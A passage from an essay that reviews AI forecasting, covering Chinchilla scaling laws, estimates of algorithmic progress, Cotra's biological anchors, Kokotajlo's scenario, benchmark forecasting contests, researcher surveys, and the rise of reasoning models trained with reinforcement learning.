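| Loss from limited size | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Total, including E | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.96 |

GPT-3's shortage of training text added four times as much to its loss as its limited size did. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a better model less than a third as large, which would also have been cheaper to run. Training on 20 tokens per parameter would have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 40% of what OpenAI used. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) similarly calculated that the new ratio of tokens to parameters let the largest models reach a given loss with a half to a quarter of the compute.

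The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the published constants fit the experiments poorly and estimated new ones, which shrink Chinchilla's lead over GPT-3 from 0.065 to 0.035 nats.

### What became of the perplexity forecast

Shakirov's forecast of a perplexity well below 10 on Wikipedia text relied partly on training with more words, but he had no measurements of how much that would help. The exponent that Hestness and colleagues found a year and a half later can be used to estimate the effect. If combining networks had lowered perplexity to about 13, then training on almost seven times as much text would have cut the loss by 12% and brought perplexity to 9.6. The same steps give about 12.7 under the less favourable reading of his trend. His methods might just have reached 10, but they would not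 have brought perplexity well below that.

Later networks did reach a perplexity well below 10, though in a different way. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 17.5 on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, although OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from the model's training data. Chinchilla reached 7.2 in 2022. The texts are not identical to those in Shakirov's source, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some test articles might have been in Chinchilla's training data. Even with some allowance for that, 7.2 is low enough to count as well below 10.

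The forecast was therefore right about the level, but reaching it took transformers and about a trillion words, rather than the recurrent networks and ten billion words he had expected. The fall also took six years, although he had thought it might come within 2016.

Perplexity was also a poor predictor of when the abilities would arrive. GPT-2 could write several connected paragraphs at a perplexity of 17.5, far above the level that Shakirov had in mind. On the One Billion Word benchmark, it scored 42, much worse than the 23.7 of the recurrent networks of 2016. The sentences in that benchmark are shuffled, so a network's ability to connect them doesn't improve its score.

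### From loss to abilities

Shakirov expected low perplexity to bring common sense because a network that writes something inconsistent has given too much probability to an inappropriate word, so its perplexity could still be lower. This is true of a perfect predictor, but we can conclude little from it about an imperfect one, because the loss is an average over all words and most of them don't require common sense.

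Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a correct inference, and that the network learns to give the right token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, which lowers an average loss of 2 by 0.0045, or about 0.2%. A network could gain this ability without anyone noticing a change in its loss curve.

The loss formula also has no term for the content of the training text. It predicts a loss of about 2.00 for both GPT-3 and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 answered 44% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla, with a predicted loss only 3% lower, answered 67.5% correctly. Gopher's training texts were different from GPT-3's and may have been better preparation for an exam.

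Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as networks grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and accuracy jumped at about 13 billion parameters, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew.

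Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. A network that gets each token right 50% of the time then scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply even if accuracy per token improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit for an answer that is almost right.

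This is good evidence that a score can jump without a sudden change inside the network, but it does not make abilities easy to forecast. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a nearly correct sum is useless to an accountant. Predicting when that score will rise requires measuring how accuracy per token improves on that particular task in smaller models. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it predicted the final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. OpenAI also acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

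The same effect can occur with whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their results in 38 tests. They assumed that the score on each test follows an S-shaped curve, flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again once it is too easy. On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Steady progress can therefore look like a breakthrough on any one test if models are passing through the steep part of its curve. The scale doesn't help much with predicting new abilities, because a model can be placed on it only after being tested.

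### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Chinchilla's ratio of model size to training data reduced the compute needed for training, without better chips. Researchers measure such gains by comparing how much compute networks from different years need to reach the same level of performance.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known open-source image networks and stopped each when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, an average improvement of 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

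The figure of 44 measures the drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet, but not how much the same improvements helped the best networks of 2019, because an improvement can help more at AlexNet's level than beyond it, or less. Hernandez and Brown also found that the first transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute. This was a larger gain in three years than image networks had made in seven, so the rate of progress depends heavily on the task.

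Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected published perplexities for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than retraining old networks. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which every parameter and every token becomes more useful each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 380, compared with about 33,000 for halving every 8 months and 17 million for halving every 5 months.

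Algorithms and compute improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Later models were usually also larger, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from compute to algorithms, or the reverse. According to an analysis by Whitfill, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this could make the estimated algorithmic progress about ten times smaller. The trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they never observed a gain that large. It would be hard to observe, because nobody trained the language networks of 2014 with anything like the compute of 2023.

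They also estimated how much of the improvement in perplexity came from better algorithms rather than larger networks and more text. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a recurrent network of 2012 and one of 2016, but only about 11% between the 2016 network and GPT-3. By this estimate, the progress in language models that followed Shakirov's forecast came mostly from scale. But the calculation excludes the role of algorithms in making scale useful, even though the transformer allowed networks to use so many chips.

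### The estimates of 2025

Perplexity on old Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of modern models, which developers train further to reason and follow instructions. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimated algorithmic progress from their scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithmic progress. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability, and leading models gained 0.297 units a year beyond the gain expected from their compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

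The range around this estimate runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Each of the three generations had only four models, and the estimated benefit of compute differed between them. The smaller that benefit, the more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The first two generations implied that algorithms improved 4- to 5-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implied 20-fold, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why.

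GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, are 1.05 units apart on the scale, which at the average rate corresponds to about 500 times as much compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and so at most ten times as much as GPT-4. That leaves a factor of at least 50 for better algorithms, better data and everything else, or about 5 times a year over less than two and a half years. The rates from the individual Llama generations give totals from about 200 to 6,000 instead of 500.

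All the models that set new records on this scale after October 2024 were reasoning models, which use extra computation on each answer. The estimate counts that gain as an improvement in training, although part of it comes from the computation used each time someone asks a question. The rate of 6 times a year is therefore hard to compare with the older figures, and the difference is not good evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up.

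### How the gains depend on scale

All of these estimates are based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones, such as an earlier training procedure or way of encoding word positions. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements since the recurrent networks of the early 2010s reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. The total factor stayed below 100 even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data.

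That is far from 22,000, apparently because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of 2016. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023, even for an older type of transformer trained in Kaplan's proportions. Chinchilla's proportions add a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements add 2.6. Multiplying 352 by these two factors gives about 3,400, which is within a factor of seven of the older estimate.

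Two changes, the transformer and a better division of compute between parameters and training text, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. In a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same eleven years of algorithmic progress bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law gives in ten years.

This result contradicts Hestness and colleagues, who found that new designs do not change how fast the error falls. They compared mostly recurrent networks, so both results may be right for the networks tested. If the best improvements show their full value only in large runs, researchers with few chips may reject a good idea because its benefit looks modest at the scale they can run.

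However, this conclusion about runs of about 10^22 FLOP is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest networks had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the factor of 352 considerably, and nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as engineers have tuned large transformers. The experiments also leave out everything since 2023, including training for reasoning. There is better evidence that the gap widens with compute than for any particular estimate of its size.

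The result also shows that a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer, which needs about half the compute of an ordinary one because it uses only some of its weights for each token. If a laboratory trains this model with more compute every year without changing the design, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the gap keeps widening, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

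Progress in repeating old results is easier to observe than progress at the frontier, and may also be faster. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of using a model with a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Better chips and competition between sellers account for part of this drop. Buyers content with last year's abilities get the full saving, but a laboratory can't use it to predict how much better its next model will be.

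### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with ten times as much compute as an older one, using methods that are three times as efficient, has 30 times as much effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The result is 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year, or ten billion times in a decade.

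They take the 3-fold annual gain partly from work on image recognition, but Hernandez and Brown's result comes to only 1.7-fold a year, and 3-fold is closer to the estimate for language models. The table shows how much this choice matters by extending each measured rate of algorithmic progress over a decade and multiplying the result by the 2.7 million-fold growth in training compute.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Algorithmic gain in ten years | Effective compute in ten years |
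|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 220 | 600 million |
| Experiments on transformers and LSTMs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 1,600 | 4 billion |
| Published perplexities, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 33,000 | 90 billion |
| Benchmark scores, 2025 estimate | 6 | 60 million | 160 trillion |

The rows differ by a factor of more than 200,000, while the uncertainty in the growth of training compute is less than tenfold, so nearly all of the uncertainty about effective compute comes from algorithms. The last row is the least reliable, because nobody measured a rate of 6 for a whole decade. Algorithms contributed more than compute on a logarithmic scale if that row is included, but compute contributed more if it is left out, which agrees with the split that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found.

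Whichever row is used, multiplying the two factors assumes that each would have grown by the same amount without the other, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is false. A laboratory that had stayed at 2016 levels of compute would have gained much less from the transformer than one that kept buying chips, so part of the "algorithmic" growth in the table comes from growth in compute.

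Whether algorithmic progress depends on scale matters mainly for forecasts. For the past decade, it affects only how much credit goes to algorithms and how much to compute, since compute did grow and laboratories benefited from both. If most of the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms came from applying one or two inventions at ever larger scale, then better algorithms could not be counted on to soften a slowdown in compute, because their progress would slow too unless researchers found another change as valuable as the transformer.

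## Forecasts made between 2020 and 2023

By 2020, forecasters had measurements of training compute going back decades and the first scaling laws, neither of which Shakirov had in 2016. Some used the new data to estimate when AI would reach human level, while others predicted test scores or described the coming years in detail. Grace and her colleagues also surveyed AI researchers again.

### From the brain to a date

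The best-known compute-based forecast is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She asked when a single project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could pay for it.

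Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. She made six guesses at the amount and called them biological anchors.

The lowest guess is based on the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. The highest guess covers all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

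Three guesses start from the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that the model would perform about as many operations per second of experience as a brain does, and that it would have as many parameters as is usual for a network of that speed. Scaling laws then gave the number of training examples. The length of each example depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but judging a business plan could take years. The required compute is therefore:

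training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The remaining guess gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but assumes a horizon of years.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
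| Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six guesses were much too low.

To estimate when a project could afford this, she assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP. From then on, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

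For the anchor with the most weight, these assumptions imply that a project could afford the model in about 2044. The largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms were by then four times as efficient as in 2020, that would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32). The anchor requires about 19 million times more effective compute than the 2025 run, which would take between 18 and 19 years to reach.

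Combining all the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### The assumed rates and the measured ones

Cotra forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is very close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. She was also close on the price of computing, for which her forecast implied 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a 2025 post by John Crox, includes an estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A single run still cost less than the billion dollars she had expected.

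Her growth rates were too low, at least compared with those of recent years:

| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.49 (2023–2025) |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41 | 2.4 (2016–2023) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.26–1.41 | 2.8 (2012–2023) |

The spending rates cover different periods, and Cotra assumed that growth would slow after a rapid rise to 2025. It is too early to say whether she was wrong about the slowdown. Her rate for algorithms can already be judged, because she meant it to describe an existing trend.

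In his retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames this rate for most of the error. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative task, because researchers can't optimize for one directly, as they can for a benchmark, and because it might require progress on several separate problems. She admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Alexander argues that AlexNet's level had become an easy target, with little left to improve, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

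The table repeats the calculation for the anchor with the most weight, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress since 2020.

| Compute needed halves every | Source of the rate | Year in which a project could afford the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Middle of Cotra's range | 2044 |
| 16 months | AlexNet, without her adjustment | 2039 |
| 14 months | Language models, slow end of the range | 2037 |
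| 8 months | Language models, central estimate | 2033 |
| 5 months | Language models, fast end of the range | 2029 |

Alexander is therefore right that this one number could move the forecast by a decade. But the measured rate is so uncertain that it leaves an eight-year range. Researchers also still disagree about how much of the measured progress came from larger training runs.

Crox's post also suggests that the error had more than one cause. He updated a model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023, which extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up research. The original model predicted that AI could do all economic work by about 2040. Crox replaced its growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with a measured rate of about 12-fold, which moved the date only to late 2034. To reach his final estimate of about 2030, he also had to cut the effective compute required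 for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He based that cut on a guess that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he said the guess was hard to ground in evidence.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The commenter suspected that social pressure had largely determined the original date, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander replied that she had little choice of estimates because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed at the time. The commenter pointed out that her revision made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could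 have given an earlier date from the start. This is a fair point about the model's flexibility, but it isn't evidence of her motives.

### Objections to the method

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the whole method was unsound. Combining rough guesses works only if each one has some connection to reality. When they all do, the errors partly cancel, so multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives a result that is off by a factor of less than five. But nematodes account for over 90% of the evolution anchor, and how much they compute has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. In this view, averaging such a number with others hides how little the forecaster knows.

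Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. There is also less reason to worry about the anchors than in 2020, because the faster effective compute grows, the less it matters which anchor is right, provided that the growth continues. The shortest and longest horizons for a brain-sized network differ by a factor of 100,000 in compute. Growth would cover that difference in more than 12 years at Cotra's rate of 2.5 times a year, but in less than five at Crox's rate of 12 times a year.

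Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, also objected that he expected some change of approach to overtake the calculation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this happened when models began to use extra computation on each answer, which made GPT-5 much better than GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander considers this a minor kink in the trend. A commenter on the post adds that the gain, worth perhaps two years of progress, cannot continue for long, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Cotra's model had no term for this inference compute, so it could not have predicted the gain.

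No transformative model existed by late 2026, so only the inputs to her forecast can be checked against what happened so far. Both sides treat her date as wrong, but they are comparing it with newer forecasts.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of the following five years. He wanted to describe the most realistic future he could, in enough detail that later events could prove him wrong.

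He expected companies to turn large language models into chatbots in 2022. He thought people would pay for them because they were fun, while intellectuals would dismiss them as shallow. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He also expected the leading models to work with images and video by 2022, which was slightly early.

For 2023, he predicted enormous hype and bitter arguments about whether the models had common sense, and both happened. He was less accurate about training, predicting that the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, and such runs took months.

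More surprisingly, he predicted that in 2024 companies would stop building much larger models and refine the ones they had, so that the largest training run would still be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024. GPT-4.5, which used about four times as much compute, wasn't released until February 2025. He also expected the hype to fade in 2024 as inflated hopes came to nothing, but AI companies kept raising their spending.

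Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Meta's program Cicero had already come close in November 2022, when it finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. He was more accurate about which methods would matter by 2025. He expected engineers to turn language models into agents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. He also expected that letting models work longer before answering would become more exciting than making them bigger. Reasoning models made both methods central to AI development from late 2024.

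Kokotajlo called 2026 the beginning of the age of AI assistants. Assistants that carry out tasks in many steps are in ordinary use. He expected them to learn this mainly from games, but they learned it more from programming and mathematics problems. He was least accurate about politics. In his story, AI-powered censorship and propaganda divide the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. China's internet was already largely separate, but the West's has not divided so completely.

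The story is probably the best forecast of this period, especially about how companies would build AI systems. But it is hard to score because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of its events, and because correct predictions are easier to remember in hindsight than wrong ones.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best results on four AI benchmarks by the end of June 2022 and in later years. The benchmarks included MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects.

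| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Classifying actions in videos | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the network | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic. Minerva, a large language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text, passed 50% three years early, almost on the day of the deadline. It scored about 34% with a single answer per problem and 50.3% when it wrote many solutions and chose the most common result. This was an early gain from inference compute, and extending the trend in past scores would not have predicted it.

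The MMLU forecast failed partly because the forecasters did not know about DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 60%. DeepMind had trained the model at the end of 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021, after the forecasters had predicted 57.1% for the following summer.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The 2016 survey of researchers covered high-level machine intelligence and 32 narrower tasks. Later surveys showed how much their answers changed as AI improved.

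Researchers' forecasts hardly moved at first. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and 2020, using a slightly easier definition of human-level AI than the 2016 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, compared with 2058 when they analysed the 2016 answers in the same way. Among the 49 people who took part in both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could be chance.

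Grace repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, and Alexander graded the answers in early 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, AI had already achieved nine of the tasks, all earlier than the new median forecasts and eight of them outside the respondents' 90% intervals. His count may be too low, because his table for the 2016 forecasts also lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved, while his table for 2022 does not.

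AI had already done some of the nine tasks before the survey went out. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that they were being asked about something harder when a task was already finished. That can't explain their answers about five tasks that they expected to take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed.

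Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task also moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept the same date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they had always said the task was the same number of years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a difficult problem, which would give the same answer in any year. Muehlhauser had noticed much the same habit in published forecasts of human-level AI. Because of this habit, a survey can look accurate by luck if the problems happen to be solved after about the usual number of years.

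*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, nearly four times as many as responded in 2022. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. Over the previous six years, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Researchers from the newly included conferences and journals gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

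ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and probably account for much of the shift. But forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. These small changes are hard to reconcile with the shift in the general date if respondents based that date on progress on particular tasks. The wording of the question also still affected forecasts more than the year's events did. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17.

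### Trends against judgement

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also misjudged the cost of training. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts they made in a tournament in 2022. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run in 2025 was $35 million, with spending doubling every 8.4 years after that. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, at an estimated cost of $40 million. Compared with the cost of GPT-4.5, Cotra's forecast of a billion dollars was about two and a half times too high, while the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of more than ten.

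Trends were therefore the better guide to inputs, but the evidence for capabilities is more mixed. Steinhardt's forecasters had past scores to extrapolate and were still far off on MATH, while Kokotajlo succeeded mainly by thinking through what engineers would do with large models once they had them. He thought highly of Cotra's framework but later replaced her biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required.

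*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND drafted mostly by language models, finds it significant that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. The review treats these methods as independent, which seems to overstate their independence, since the people behind them read each other's work and use the same chatbots. A single impressive product can therefore move every forecast at once. The review also notes that few such forecasts have reached their predicted dates, which leaves little evidence about which method to trust more.

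Critics could find the mistake in Cotra's model because its parameters were explicit. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the report's result depended on a few numbers to which she had given little thought, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organization Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates before 2030, although a plausible rate of algorithmic progress was enough on its own to bring her most heavily weighted anchor within reach by 2029.

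## Reasoning models and agents, 2023 to 2026

In late 2024, many people in the industry thought AI progress was about to stall. The most quantitative argument was that developers would run out of text for training. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on good text more than once. They expected the largest models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

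Such dates can be derived from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D², so the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 41 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which the largest runs would reach in early 2028 if their compute kept growing 4.4 times a year.

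TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in November 2024 that larger models no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025. It was trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4. But in OpenAI's own comparison, it solved only 37% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, while a small model called o3-mini solved 87%. People had probably expected too much of GPT-4.5. GPT-4 had used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so on a logarithmic scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only a little more than half as large.

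In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding just as Moore's law might. He also doubted that better prediction would ever make networks reliable, and thought they would have to be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

The shortage of text and the disappointing runs were problems with one way of improving models, which was to train ever larger networks to predict ever more human writing. By the time these arguments became popular, OpenAI had already released a model that improved in a different way.

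### Training on problems with checkable answers

That model was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. It was the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one for its model R1 in January 2025. Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and repeats the following steps:

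1. The training program picks a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes several complete solutions, including the working. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
3. A checking program gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
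4. The training program subtracts the average reward of the group from each solution's reward. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in solutions with positive scores become more likely and those in solutions with negative scores less likely.

This stage of training uses reinforcement learning, the method Kokotajlo had expected engineers to apply to language models. Nobody has to write example solutions, because the method only needs a way to check the answer. The network produces its own training text, so a shortage of human writing doesn't limit this stage.

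The method has other limits. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the network learns nothing, so the problems must be the right difficulty. The method also rewards any faulty steps that come before a correct answer. Most importantly, the check has to be quick and reliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work whose success is too vague or too slow to confirm.

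DeepSeek applied these steps to a pretrained network without first training it on worked examples. The share of AIME problems the network solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions became much longer during training, probably because longer reasoning led to the right answer more often.

### More computation for each answer

Inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens generated, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes about 20 times as much computation as one with 500. A user can also use more compute by asking for many solutions and choosing among them, as Google did with Minerva.

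OpenAI's announcement of o1 compared it on the AIME with GPT-4o, the company's ordinary model at the time. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one solution per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 solutions, and to 93% when a trained scoring program chose from 1,000. Writing 64 solutions instead of one therefore took 64 times the computation and removed only about a third of the errors. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning within a single solution, but these figures don't separate the two.

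According to TIME, the best model of June 2023 scored barely better than chance on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions whose answers are hard to look up. In September 2024, o1 became the first model to beat human experts in the relevant fields, and o3, which OpenAI announced that December, improved on o1's score by about 10%.

The same training also helped agents. An agent is a model plus a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, see the results and choose its next step. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before o3, and TIME credits better scaffolds with much of that period's progress.

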